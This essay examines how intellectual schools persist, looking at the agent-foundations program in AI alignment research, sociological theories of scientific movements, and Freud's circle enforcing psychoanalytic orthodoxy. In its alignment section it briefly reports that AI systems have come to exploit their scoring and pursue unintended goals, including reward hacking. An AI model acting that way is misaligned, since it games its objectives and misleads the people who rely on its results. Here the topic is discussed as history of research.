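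Researchers who wrongly believe in the new method will keep testing it until their own results correct them, but those who wrongly dismiss it will never collect the evidence that they are wrong. A school that works hard on its founder's idea should therefore eventually find out if the idea is bad, provided that it can run tests at all. The greater danger is that its members will never test good alternatives that the founder taught them to ignore.

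The model also assumes that people report honestly and follow their own judgment. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) drops this assumption and finds that a group can hold a stable false belief because its members want to agree with their neighbors. It also discusses a model by Mohseni and Williams (2017), in which people's stated opinions carry especially little information when everyone is linked to one central individual, the arrangement most like a founder with followers.

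Some evidence of the same problem comes from biomedicine. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) examines claims about how drugs affect genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on several papers supporting a claim, they were more likely to cite the same literature and use the same methods, and the claim was much less likely to replicate. These groups are much smaller than a school, but the finding suggests that ten papers from one group may provide little more evidence than a single paper.

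### The defense of alignment's early program

Vanessa Kosoy's reply to Wei Dai is close to Lakatos's argument. Kosoy wrote that researchers have to avoid both dismissing truly puzzling thought experiments and doubting endlessly. One such thought experiment is Newcomb's problem, in which someone must choose between boxes whose contents depend on an earlier prediction of that choice. On endless doubt, Kosoy argued that every useful idea starts half-formed, so people who demand secure foundations from the start will never make progress.

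A critic in the same discussion said that translating a philosophical problem into mathematics would remove everything that made people care about it. The critic also thought that the hard questions about values have no correct answers. Kosoy replied that human preferences are bound to be complicated because humans are, but that the question of what it means for anything to have preferences may have a simple answer, just as the laws of continent formation are simpler than the shape of Africa. This idea is the core of Kosoy's program, and it is still unproven. The warning about doubt is a good reason to let people pursue the program, but it would apply equally to a program with no future.

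Even some skeptics want the work to continue. *We are confused about agency*, a post critical of much research on the nature of agents, makes an exception for Kosoy and a colleague, Alexander Appel, because they attack the problem directly and are very good at it. It adds that "the correct number of researchers taking this path is not zero," a conclusion Kitcher reached mathematically.

In his 2026 retrospective, Richard Ngo makes the stronger claim that the early program was the right one and that its successors abandoned it without good reason. He thinks science advances when people invent concepts that together replace an older way of seeing a subject, and that the early circle around Yudkowsky was unusually good at this. One of his examples is the idea that a trained system could have goals that differ from the objective it was trained on. Another is a 2013 paper by Christiano and others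 on how a logical system can assign probabilities to statements about its own truth. A logic professor told Ngo that the result belongs in every textbook.

Ngo also prefers deep theory for a reason specific to alignment. Researchers want methods that will still work on systems far more capable than any they can test, and scientific theories are the clearest examples of knowledge that extends that far. He contrasts this approach with that of a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, who told him the best way to track the company's progress was to use its model, Claude, and see how aligned it was.

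Ngo blames funders for part of the change. Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in 2016, with $500,000, and around the same time gave the AI researcher Stuart Russell ten times as much for a center at Berkeley. The following year it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. An Open Philanthropy staff member explained that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers". Ngo objects that these researchers did not yet take the danger seriously, so their taste was a poor guide. That is a fair criticism of the reasoning, but it is less clear that MIRI's 9 percent share was wrong. The division-of-labor argument supports giving a minority program some funding, but it does not show that 9 percent is too little.

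Other researchers made the change too, and Ngo includes himself. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) calls it a significant mistake to have pushed so hard for engagement with the concepts of mainstream machine learning. *What just happened?* adds that when Christiano contrasted "prosaic" alignment with the attempt to understand intelligence, he overlooked the possibility that engineers might build powerful AI without such understanding while alignment researchers might still need it to make that AI safe. Around 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In practice they worked on training models from human feedback, which they justified as a first step, but Ngo says the next step essentially never came.

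Readers raised several objections in the comments on both posts. The most damaging came from an early contributor to agent foundations, whose result underlies a well-known paper on cooperation between programs that can reason about each other's code. This person sees little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems companies are now building, and called the subject "only" an extremely fun field of math and philosophy. Enthusiasts rarely say this about their own work, so the remark deserves more weight than a rival's would.

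Another commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that only a few researchers have seriously tried to find one. A subject can indeed look hopeless just before someone explains it. But Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their examples don't show how often such attempts fail.

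A third commenter argued that engineering often has to come first, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. One response was that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research on heat. Watt denied that Black's theory had suggested his improvements, so the example supports the commenter's argument more than that response implies.

Others pointed to promising theory outside MIRI's tradition, including singular learning theory, which studies how neural networks learn, and work that defines agents with causal diagrams. Ngo answered that none of this requires hands-on work with language models, and that he would count some of it, including the causal work, as agent foundations. The program is doing better if it is defined that broadly, but it is then no longer much of a founder's program.

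The early program has a mixed record by Lakatos's test. The warning that AI systems would exploit their scoring and pursue unintended goals has come true in ordinary models. Yudkowsky's expectation of a very sudden rise to superintelligence has held up less well, as Ngo accepts. Neither forecast came from the mathematics of ideal agents, and Ngo's examples from that part of the program are concepts and theorems rather than confirmed predictions. He admits that nobody has yet built on several of them in ways that make their depth obvious. He also says he dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in the field and took it up only two years ago, so his support for it does not come from having started there.

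A further objection is that researchers who hold back a dangerous result cannot expect the fame that attracts Kitcher's ambitious scientists to an unpopular program, which will make them famous if it works. A commenter from ACS, a research group that studies agents made up of other agents, recalled that in early 2023 its members had several ideas for making language models more capable but chose not to publish them and continued with theory. They got almost no credit, and the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. Another commenter replied that anyone who truly expected AI to kill them would accept the loss. The ACS commenter answered that most people's beliefs shift until the better-paid work seems harmless or even helpful.

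## The view that organization decides which schools last

The ACS researchers had trouble keeping people and raising money, and neither problem depended on whether their theory was right. Some sociologists of science think most schools survive or fail for organizational reasons like these, and that survival is therefore better evidence of good organization than of good ideas. On this view, whether a school lasts depends less on whether its founder was right or open to criticism than on whether someone arranged for a second generation of researchers.

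### How a group becomes a specialty

In *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972), Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins reported four features shared by groups that had changed their disciplines: an intellectual leader, an organizational leader, a place where members worked together, and a few years of intense activity. The two leaders are often different people. Descartes, for example, was the intellectual leader of a circle that the friar Marin Mersenne organized. *Mapping the Structure of Science* summarizes the 1972 study as finding that small, socially coherent groups can produce major changes within a discipline.

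Mullins also proposed stages by which such a group grows. He based them on the phage group, scientists who tried to learn how genes carry information by studying viruses that infect bacteria. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, describes the stages and Mullins's reasons why groups stall.

| Stage | Who belongs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two or more established scientists who have come to see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without being in contact | They train no students and drift to other problems |
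| Network | Pairs and trios who talk regularly, write papers together and begin to recruit | They make no breakthrough that attracts others |
| Cluster | At least three researchers with doctorates, plus graduate students, at one or a few institutions | It still depends on personal ties, so it may not survive departures or the loss of a supportive institution |
| Specialty | Researchers at many institutions, with regular training and posts of their own | New students stop coming, for instance after a scientific revolution |

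Mullins's "normal" stage is closer to the period before a paradigm, when people work on a topic without much coordination, than to Kuhn's normal science.

Most groups never get through these stages. Mullins suggested that the most important difference is whether members follow a theoretical program or move from one empirical problem to the next. That is a large concession to the role of ideas, but he thought a program also needed a training center, money and someone to organize the work.

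The phage group had all of these. In the early 1940s Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, realized that ordinary university teaching would not give him enough students soon enough to follow up the first discoveries he had made with Salvador Luria. He therefore started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island that also offered seminars and money for young researchers. More than 40 percent of the group were physicists. Even most of the earliest members did not stay, and steady recruitment kept the group going. Mullins concluded that the network had not formed around a few continuously productive founders.

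Harvey objects that Mullins already knew the phage group had succeeded when he decided who had belonged to it. Anyone who works backwards like this can link people into networks until they fit the stages. Mullins's later work on American sociology has the same weakness. He blamed the breakup of the Chicago school partly on the death of the philosopher George Herbert Mead, without mentioning the Depression or the 1934 retirement of Robert Park, another leading figure. The model also leaves out how researchers decide that a result is correct.

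A fairer test has to include groups that failed. In *Theory Groups and the Study of Language in North America*, Murray (1994) applied a formal version of Griffith and Mullins's theory to linguists, including theorists around whom no group ever formed. One finding complicates the picture of young rebels who have to build their own institutions. Chomsky's movement got early help from Bernard Bloch, who edited the journal *Language* and belonged to the older school that the movement later attacked. By the end of the book, Murray had simplified his original model.

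### Why only a few schools survive at once

Mullins studied one group at a time, but schools also compete with each other. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), Randall Collins traced chains of teachers and pupils among more than 2,600 philosophers in Asia and the West. His *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (2002) summarizes the main pattern as a "law of small numbers": in a creative period, between three and six such chains link the major figures of one generation to the next. When more than six schools thrive at once, several fail to recruit followers and die out in the next generation.

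The number of positions in a field has a lower limit because a new position needs an opponent, and once two sides are arguing, someone else can reject both. It has an upper limit because people in the field can follow only a few positions closely enough to argue with them. A thinker with good teachers, contacts and ideas can therefore still find no audience.

Arthur Schopenhauer is Collins's main example. He lectured at the University of Berlin in 1820, when Hegel's lectures there were popular, and almost nobody noticed. Other German Idealists already had the field's attention, and his philosophy looked like a variation on that of his former teacher, Fichte. In the 1850s and 1860s, after readers had turned against Hegel, Schopenhauer found a following that came to include Wagner and Nietzsche. But in 1851 he had also published a collection of essays that was much easier to read than his earlier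 work, so the turn against Hegel may not fully explain his success.

In this theory, money affects schools only indirectly, by determining how many people can make a living as intellectuals. Rivalry then determines how they divide. When Prussia reformed its universities in the early nineteenth century, the Idealists led the reform and benefited from the new posts, but they split into followers of Fichte, Schelling, Hegel and others. A founder's success should therefore make the school more likely to divide. Schools that lose their support tend to merge. As India's Buddhist monastic universities declined, their philosophers combined older rival doctrines into a common defense. Collins also thinks that a field with only one school stagnates, because its members have nobody to argue against.

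The evidence for the law has a serious weakness. Collins ranked philosophers by how much space histories of philosophy gave them, and Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, points out that these were mostly twentieth-century professional histories. Fuller objects that Collins reproduces the profession's tidy picture of its own past. The same problem could affect the count itself, because a historian who has to explain a period to students will sort its thinkers into a handful of positions, whether or not people at the time could have followed more.

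The law also applies least well to natural science. Collins argues that since about 1600 scientists have usually settled their disputes and moved on to new ones, so rival schools persist only at the research front. In the 2002 essay he sets natural science aside and says the law holds for philosophy, the social sciences and the humanities.

### Schools as social movements

Scott Frickel and Neil Gross drew on research about protest in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), which defines a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program against resistance from others in the field. These movements are organized and temporary. They are also political, because their success would change who gets jobs, money and attention. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* discusses the theory's four propositions and the processes behind them.

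1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a field object to its main tendencies. Newcomers can have a similar effect. In the 1960s, women and African American scholars who entered urban studies found that its accepted ideas did not match their experience.
2. A movement is more likely to succeed when it can get key resources, such as research funding, jobs, rare equipment or data, and prestige. Private patrons are one source of these.
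3. A movement is more likely to succeed the more places it has where members can spend time with possible recruits. These include laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments.
4. Success depends on whether members present their ideas in a way that connects with what others in the field already care about.

Frickel and Gross arrived at the propositions by comparing case studies, including some of movements that failed. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects that they list helpful conditions without showing in detail how those conditions produce a result, and that "general theory" is therefore too strong a name. The objection is fair. Few would deny that money helps a movement, but the second proposition leaves open how much is enough and what happens when a well-funded movement is wrong.

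In 2014 MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked Scott Frickel who might put this research to practical use (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field, but compared the theory to a recipe still under development. He called the belief that the best new ideas drive science "largely mistaken". In his view, ideas win when their supporters build alliances strong enough to overturn an orthodoxy or hold off challengers, although the ideas themselves are also necessary.

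By then other sociologists had mostly extended the theory without challenging its main argument. Mikaila Arthur examined how social movements outside universities change what academics study, and John Parker and Edward Hackett added the role of emotions in a movement's growth. Frickel told Muehlhauser that more case studies would not be enough, because a detailed history of one movement reveals little about movements in general. He wanted to compare many movements over long periods to find out whether they come in waves, as protests do. He thought new interdisciplinary social sciences seemed to cluster in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, but he had no systematic way to count them.

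In *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied a related question with data on that scale. They used software to extract phrases from the titles and abstracts of more than 38 million articles, and identified 56,540 phrases that first appeared in 1993 or later, including "CRISPR", which they date to 2002. For each phrase, they counted the later articles that used it, and recorded who those articles' authors worked with and which other ideas appeared alongside it.

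Ideas spread furthest when they reached wide networks of unrelated authors, kept a consistent meaning, appeared with other prominent ideas and fitted existing lines of research. These conditions mattered more later in an idea's life than at the start. The result supports Frickel and Gross's view that networks and a connection to the field's concerns are important. It also suggests that ideas may spread less well from a close-knit school whose members mostly write with each other. But counting phrases only measures how much an idea is used, and an idea can spread among people who are mistaken about it.

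### Early alignment research as a movement

Early alignment research fits Frickel and Gross's definition, because its members wanted AI researchers to take seriously a danger that most of the field dismissed. Their first proposition doesn't describe its origins well, because Yudkowsky had no standing in computer science and Bostrom's was in philosophy. Complaints from high-status AI researchers, such as Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, came later.

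The proposition about resources fits better. Donors paid for MIRI's research when universities had few posts for it, and experimental work later grew with grants from Open Philanthropy, though the funder was partly following AI researchers' opinion. Frickel and Gross had laboratories and conferences in mind as places to recruit, but a forum can also serve that purpose. LessWrong kept readers in contact with the founders for years, even if they lived on different continents.

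The fourth proposition helps explain why some of the founders' concerns spread further than their mathematics. Agent foundations had little to do with the daily work of people who trained neural networks. In 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented side effects and reward hacking as engineering problems and used a cleaning robot as its main example. An engineer could start on those problems without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

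This is a reasonable account of how alignment research grew, but it would read much the same if the danger were imaginary.

### What would count against this view

How well a school is organized does not show whether it is a good one. Frickel's own example is the dispute over climate change, in which deniers organized first and blocked policies to reduce emissions, although climate scientists had the better data. Anyone judging the two sides only by their early organization would have backed the wrong one. But the phage group was also well organized, and it helped found molecular biology.

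The view predicts that, of two schools with equally good evidence, the one with more students and posts should last longer. A school that loses its funding should shrink even while its results are good. If Collins is right, a school that wins should soon divide, and new schools should appear when new kinds of posts or funding do. Some evidence is consistent with this view. For example, after a star scientist died, outsiders were slower to enter the star's subfield if the star's coauthors still judged grant applications.

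It would count against the view if a school kept its money, posts and students but collapsed because a rival had better results, or if an idea succeeded with nobody organizing on its behalf. Mendel's theory comes close to the second case. A sociologist would expect its long neglect, since Mendel had no school, but in 1900 botanists who had crossed plants themselves reported the same ratios and recognized his priority. Defenders of the organizational view can reply that the theory still needed energetic promoters, such as the English biologist William Bateson. But Bateson was promoting a result that other people could check in their own gardens, whereas Schopenhauer's admirers had only his books to go back to. This may be one reason why Collins's law works better for philosophy than for genetics.

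How well a field is organized can also depend on the quality of its evidence. In many successful fields, researchers begin in separate groups and gradually join into one large network of coauthors. Cold fusion, the supposed release of nuclear energy at room temperature, led to hundreds of publications, but its researchers never formed such a network. One plausible reason is that they could not reliably reproduce each other's results.

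## How Freud's circle enforced agreement in psychoanalysis

Unlike cold fusion researchers, psychoanalysts built an international network, but they too had trouble checking each other's results. Sigmund Freud, a Viennese neurologist, developed psychoanalysis in the 1890s to treat neuroses such as hysteria and phobias. He thought that people repress unacceptable wishes, many of them sexual and from childhood, by pushing them out of awareness, and that these wishes return as symptoms. In treatment, patients say whatever comes to mind and the analyst interprets it. Freud believed that patients recover once they recognize what they had repressed.

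Freud did not let anyone watch him treat patients. *Anonymity, Neutrality, and Confidentiality in the Actual Methods of Sigmund Freud* (1998), a review of 43 of his cases, concludes that he never explicitly described his actual method in his writings and that nobody can replicate it. Colleagues had to judge whether he was right from his published accounts, their own patients, and their own experience of being analyzed.

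### The breaks with Adler, Stekel and Jung

In 1910 Freud and his Hungarian colleague Sándor Ferenczi founded the International Psychoanalytic Association. Freud wanted a younger leader to take over his authority and an official body to tell the public which ideas were not psychoanalysis. He chose the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung as president. The Viennese members objected strongly, and one of them, the physician Alfred Adler, said he feared censorship.

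Freud tried to placate the Viennese. He made Adler leader of their local group and let him edit a new journal with Wilhelm Stekel, another early follower, though Freud kept a veto. This kept the peace for about a year. But Adler had come to believe that neurosis grows out of feelings of inferiority and a striving for power, with sexual wishes playing a minor part. In 1911 Freud made him resign from the journal, and Adler left the Vienna group to found his own. Freud then fell out with Stekel too, left him the journal and hurriedly started another, which first appeared in January 1913.

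Jung's departure was more serious, because he was Freud's chosen heir. He no longer treated the libido as specifically sexual, and he read the Oedipus complex, a child's desire for one parent and rivalry with the other, as largely symbolic. At the association's 1913 congress in Munich, Freud said he could not accept these views as a legitimate development of psychoanalysis. Two fifths of those present refused to vote for Jung, but the rest re-elected him as president, which showed that Freud could not count on the membership at that point.

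Freud replied with a history of the movement. According to No Subject's encyclopedia entry on the work, *On the History of the Psychoanalytic Movement*, he wrote it in a rage in early 1914 and called it a "bomb". He said he did not mean to refute Adler and Jung, only to show that their theories contradicted the principles of psychoanalysis and should not be called psychoanalysis. But he did offer some arguments against them. For example, Adler had connected neurosis with bodily defects, and Freud pointed out that a great many people with such defects never become neurotic.

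Freud also had an explanation for why Adler and Jung had left. Analysts call a patient's opposition to painful truths "resistance", and Freud had seen patients accept part of an analysis and then reject all of it when a deeper resistance took over. He wrote that he had to learn that the same thing can happen to analysts. On this account, Adler and Jung had lost an understanding they once had, rather than found a mistake in the theory.

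### The Committee and Freud's hold on Vienna

Ernest Jones, a Welsh physician, had already proposed another way of keeping order, in which a small group of trustworthy analysts would form an "Old Guard" around Freud. Freud File's *secret committee* dates his letter to July 30, 1912, after a conversation with Ferenczi in Vienna. Freud was delighted and insisted on secrecy. No Subject's *Secret committee (psychoanalysis)* lists the original members as Jones, Ferenczi, Otto Rank, Hanns Sachs and Karl Abraham, with Max Eitingon joining in 1919. The committee first met on May 25, 1913, when Freud gave each member an ancient engraved stone for a ring.

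The Committee's members had only one formal obligation, which Young and Weimer relate from Jones's biography of Freud. They promised not to depart publicly from a fundamental tenet, such as repression, the unconscious or infantile sexuality, before discussing it with the others. A member could still publish after that discussion. The Committee's practical power mattered more than this promise. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Freud authorized it to manage much of the movement, including the choice of journal editors and of officials in various countries. Ordinary members of the movement could not object, because they did not know the Committee existed. Sachs first revealed it in 1944, according to No Subject's *Secret Committee*.

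In February 1919, Ernest Jones dissolved the London Psycho-Analytical Society because of disagreements with several Jungian members and formed a new society in its place, according to the British Psychoanalytical Society's *Ernest Jones disbands the London Psycho-Analytical Society*.

Accounts of the Committee's end differ. Young and Weimer attribute it to the breaks with Rank and Ferenczi in the 1920s, while The Freud File says the Committee lasted 20 years. Jones remembered ten years of harmony and Sachs five. Freud wrote to Ferenczi, "I have survived the Committee that was supposed to succeed me." Freud's daughter Anna took Rank's place in 1924.

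Freud had little need for a committee in Vienna because his followers there depended on him for their income. Abram Kardiner, an American who went to Vienna to be analyzed by Freud, recalled that Freud supplied patients to the city's whole group of analysts and had great influence over their advancement. Kardiner thought this produced both loyalty and corruption. An analyst who left the movement could lose colleagues, citations and referrals. Freud's opinion also affected what people published. His follower Hermann Nunberg said that authors often dropped a paper after Freud received it coolly.

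The historian Paul Roazen suspected that Freud never realized how strongly he influenced his pupils and so mistook their reports for independent confirmation. If Roazen is right, Freud weakened his own evidence, because a dozen of these reports may have supported his theories little more than one would.

### The training analysis

Shortly before they broke, Jung complained to Freud that treating pupils like patients was a blunder because it produced "either slavish sons or impudent puppies." He added that nobody dared ask Freud what he would say to a patient who tried to analyze the analyst. Yet the institutes' most lasting means of control, the requirement that trainees be analyzed themselves, was probably Jung's idea.

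Freud's circle enforced agreement partly through the training analysis, in which every future analyst first becomes a patient. Innamorati and Sarracino (2012) point out in *Training Analysis* that in 1912 Freud credited the practice to Jung's Zurich school. After Freud and Jung fell out, the movement instead credited Nunberg, who had called at a 1918 congress for analysis to be compulsory. Innamorati and Sarracino suspect that Jung was thinking of his own overinvolvement with a patient, Sabina Spielrein, and wanted to save others from the same mistake.

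Max Eitingon made it a rule that analysts must first be analyzed themselves. The Israel Psychoanalytic Society's *Eitingon, Dr. Max* quotes his 1922 report on the Berlin clinic he helped run, in which he wrote that nobody should aspire to practice without having been through analysis. In 1925 he proposed the Berlin training system as an international standard, and institutes elsewhere adopted it. The system consisted of the candidate's own analysis, theoretical seminars, and the treatment of patients under an experienced analyst's supervision.

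A candidate's career now depended on the analyst who interpreted what the candidate said. In the 1950s, the British analyst Edward Glover observed that if a candidate objected to an interpretation, the analyst could classify the objection as resistance, and the candidate could not qualify without overcoming resistance to the analyst's satisfaction. Glover saw "a tendency inherent in the training situation to perpetuate error", and thought it grew stronger the longer the analysis went on.

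Some objections are defensive, because people do deny painful truths, and an analyst who accepted every denial would learn very little. But to tell a defensive objection from a correct one, the analyst needs evidence independent of the disputed theory, which is rarely available in the consulting room.

This makes it hard to learn anything from the agreement institutes produced. Agreement supports a theory only to the extent that people would have disagreed if it were false. Suppose 90 percent of candidates would finish training convinced of a theory if it were true, and 30 percent if it were false. An outsider who began at 50 percent confidence should move to 75 percent on learning that a candidate accepts the theory. If the training would convince 85 percent of candidates of a false theory, the outsider should move only to about 51 percent. Nobody knows the real figures for any institute,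 but treating objections as symptoms pushes them toward the second case.

The training analysis had a practical use at first. Before 1912 no text described psychoanalytic technique, so the easiest way to learn how an analysis worked was to have one. Early training analyses were also short. In 1928 Ferenczi, whom many analysts remember as the champion of long ones, described a course of two or three years, with the candidate in daily analysis for the first half. Freud wrote in 1937 that a training analysis could only be "short and incomplete".

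After Freud's death, the training analyses that institutes required grew to hundreds of hours, at five sessions a week in some institutes, and candidates paid for them. Many candidates had a second analysis "for themselves" after finishing the one "for the Institute". Yet Innamorati and Sarracino found no serious attempt to measure whether the training analysis makes anyone a better therapist, and they cite research on ordinary patients that found no further benefit from more than two sessions a week. They conclude that the remaining reasons for the requirement are institutional, since training analysts earn a good income from it and can choose heirs who respect orthodoxy.

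Otto Kernberg, a prominent analyst, mocked the training system in a paper on thirty ways to destroy the creativity of candidates. By 2012, only the French and Uruguayan institutes in the international association let candidates see any analyst they liked, with no control or evaluation by the institute.

### Room for disagreement

Some people who knew Freud well blamed his followers more than him. Helene Deutsch, whom he had analyzed, wrote in *Freud and his Pupils* (1940), soon after his death, that each member of his circle wanted to be the favorite and cared more about Freud's esteem than about whether his findings were true. But she denied that Freud had wanted this, and said he had no love for the supposed yes-men. Her own career lends her view some support. According to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Helene Deutsch*, Freud could hinder the development of pupils, especially very talented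 men, but he brought out her most creative abilities.

Freud told a patient in the late 1920s that "the goody-goodies are no good and the naughty ones go away". In 1936 he had his daughter tell the Vienna society not to identify psychoanalysis with him. *Sigmund Freud*, a critical essay on his ideas, quotes his published defence that an intolerant man could never have kept so many intelligent people around him. This argument is weak because people who need referrals may stay with an intolerant man. Roazen's account also casts doubt on the idea that Freud longed for originality. Roazen thought the highest compliment Freud paid a pupil in those years was that the pupil had expressed one of Freud's own ideas better.

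Freud did not always get his way. He wanted to admit analysts without medical degrees, but gave in when Abraham Brill, the leading American analyst, threatened to take the Americans out of the association.

The British society is the best evidence that analysts could disagree about fundamentals and stay together. Melanie Klein, who had moved to London in the 1920s, traced mental conflict to the first months of life, much earlier than Freud had. Anna Freud, who arrived with her father in 1938, opposed her bitterly. During the Second World War their followers argued over Klein's theories in a long series of formal meetings, and by 1946 they had agreed to separate training courses within one society. A Middle Group, later called the Independents, joined neither side. Haynal's *Michael Balint, continuateur de l'oeuvre de Ferenczi* places Balint, a Hungarian-born analyst, among its members.

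So disagreement among analysts did not have to end in expulsion. But British analysts reached their settlement after Freud had died, and they kept the training analysis. Candidates could now choose between orthodoxies. That was an improvement, though nobody gained a way to find out which orthodoxy was right.

### What loosened Freud's hold

Young and Weimer think that Freud's theory began to develop independently of him only after he died in 1939. Their best evidence comes from Heinz Hartmann, the leading figure in ego psychology, who told Jones in 1955 that a genius could inhibit those closest to him and that this had been central to the history of psychoanalysis. Hartmann argued that some mental functions, such as perception and memory, develop without conflict over forbidden wishes, which gave analysts something to study besides repression.

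The timing is less clear-cut than Young and Weimer suggest. Hartmann presented his main ideas to the Vienna society in 1937, and Klein worked out much of her theory in London while Freud was still alive. Klein's distance from Vienna may have helped her as much as Freud's death did. The training analysis also became more demanding after he died.

In a 1994 letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum cites Morris Eagle's argument that Heinz Kohut's "self-psychology" rejects virtually every one of Freud's major tenets. Kohut blamed patients' problems on early failures in a child's environment instead of repressed wishes, and thought they recover through the analyst's empathy rather than insight. Adler and Jung had left Freud's circle over smaller differences, but by Kohut's time analysts could express such views and still call themselves psychoanalysts.

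Psychiatrists outside the school needed psychoanalysis less and less. In the 1950s they began to use drugs that relieved psychosis and depression, which a doctor could prescribe without any theory of repression. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-III, a new edition of its diagnostic manual that defined most disorders by their symptoms and left their causes open. Psychiatrists who disagreed about Freud could now agree that a patient was depressed, and researchers could recruit comparable groups of patients for trials. Drug companies already had to show in controlled trials that their products worked, and analysts, who had mostly relied on case histories, came under pressure to do the same.

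### Why a cure does not confirm the theory

When people suspected that he put ideas into his patients' heads, Freud replied that only interpretations which tally with what is real in the patient will succeed. Grünbaum, in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), reconstructed this reply as an argument with two premises and named it the "tally argument".

1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neurosis.
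2. Only such insight can cure a neurosis.

If both premises are true, every real cure is evidence that the analyst interpreted the patient correctly, and many cures together support the theory behind the interpretations. Grünbaum replied that Freud never established either premise. If people also recover with other treatments, or with none, the second premise is false and a cure proves nothing about repression.

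According to Richardson's *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis*, the classic charge against Freudian theory is that one can explain whatever success analysis has without mentioning repression or insight. The obvious alternative explanation is suggestion, in which patients notice what their analyst expects, come up with memories and associations that fit, and feel better because they expect to. They would then agree with the analyst and improve even if the theory were wrong.

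The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Grünbaum owed his readers an account of how suggestion works. As Grünbaum replied, he didn't need one, because drug researchers were right to allow for placebo effects long before anyone understood them. Other critics have said that Grünbaum misread Freud, who they say never thought that cures were his only evidence. Grünbaum answered that testability in the clinic took up only 30 of his book's 310 pages. His main complaint was that the evidence Freud offered failed to support the theory.

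Grünbaum wanted evidence from outside the clinic. To show that one thing causes another, researchers have to compare how often the effect occurs with and without the supposed cause. Freud had proposed that nobody develops paranoid delusions without repressed homosexuality, but Grünbaum pointed to openly homosexual people who had such delusions. Freud also assumed that people tend to forget what is painful. Grünbaum observed that people remember many painful experiences vividly, as Freud himself remembered being humiliated by his father. He added that Freud had never tried to count how often people forget painful experiences and how often they remember them.

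Nagel conceded that many of Freud's general hypotheses were probably false. He valued Freud for extending ordinary explanations of behavior to motives that people do not know they have, and he thought individual cases could make such explanations credible. They sometimes do, but Kohut, Klein and Freud would each explain the same patient differently. Grünbaum asked whose intuition should decide between them, and Nagel had no good answer.

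In the same exchange, the psychologist Howard Shevrin described the sort of evidence that might help. His team had analysts pick out words they thought were related to the unconscious causes of each patient's phobia, then showed the patient these words, sometimes too briefly to see consciously. The patients' brain responses grouped the words together only when the patients had not consciously seen them. This supports the idea that people process meaning unconsciously, but it does not show that the unconscious conflict caused the phobia.

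### Freud's decline and the therapy's results

Yeung (2021), in *Is the Influence of Freud Declining in Psychology and Psychiatry?*, counted 42,571 papers that cited Freud between 1956 and 2020.

| Field | Share of papers citing Freud, early in the period | Share later |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | About 3% in the late 1950s | About 1% in the 2010s |
| Psychiatry | 4–4.5% in the late 1950s | Just under 0.5% in the 2010s |
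| Psychoanalysis | 10–20% before the 1980s | 25–30% since the 2000s |

Freud's share rose slightly in literary studies. Yeung also cites a survey of American undergraduate teaching in which humanities departments offered 60 percent of the courses with psychoanalytic content and psychology departments 14 percent.

A fall in citations may not mean that a field rejected Freud, because scientists stop citing an author whose ideas have become common knowledge. Yeung also did not check whether the papers that cited Freud agreed with him, and the database began to cover some fields much more fully in the 1970s, which could distort their percentages. Even so, common knowledge is a weak explanation for the fall in psychiatry, where drugs and symptom-based diagnosis had replaced much of what Freud taught. Psychoanalysts, by contrast, cited him more than before even though they had given up many of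 his doctrines.

They also kept treating patients. The British analyst Fonagy (2015) reviewed the evidence for psychodynamic therapy, the family of treatments that descends from psychoanalysis, when it was "on the retreat around the world" because critics doubted its scientific credibility. Researchers have since run more trials, and Fonagy co-wrote a recent review of them. *Long‐Term Psychodynamic Psychotherapy for Depression* (Moser, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 randomized trials with 1,992 participants, in which the therapy lasted at least nine months and 30 sessions. By the end, patients who had received it were less depressed than the comparison groups by 0.34 standard deviations, which would make the average patient less depressed than about 63 percent of the comparison patients. The advantage over other structured treatments, such as cognitive behavioral therapy, was 0.27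 standard deviations.

These effects are modest but useful. Most of the trials had some risk of bias, and several members of the team work at Anna Freud, a London mental health charity that grew out of Anna Freud's clinic, so a replication by people with no stake in the therapy would be welcome. Shorter versions look less distinctive. *The Efficacy of Experiential Dynamic Therapies* (Lilliengren, Mechler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 trials of short treatments that concentrate on emotion. Patients did much better than those given no active treatment, but at the end of therapy they did not do significantly better than those in active comparison groups. *Short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy for social anxiety disorder* also reports no significant difference from active controls.

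Moser and colleagues define psychodynamic therapy by what therapists do. Therapists explore emotions and how the patient avoids them, look for patterns in the patient's relationships, including the one with the therapist, and ask how past experience affects the present. A therapist can do this without believing in the Oedipus complex or in the sexual origin of neurosis. The trials therefore measure whether patients improve, but do little to answer Grünbaum's objections to Freud's explanation of the improvement. To test that explanation, researchers would have to vary the supposed cause, for instance by giving some patients interpretations that are correct according to the theory and others equally plausible interpretations that are not.

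## How the Copenhagen interpretation kept its rivals at the margin

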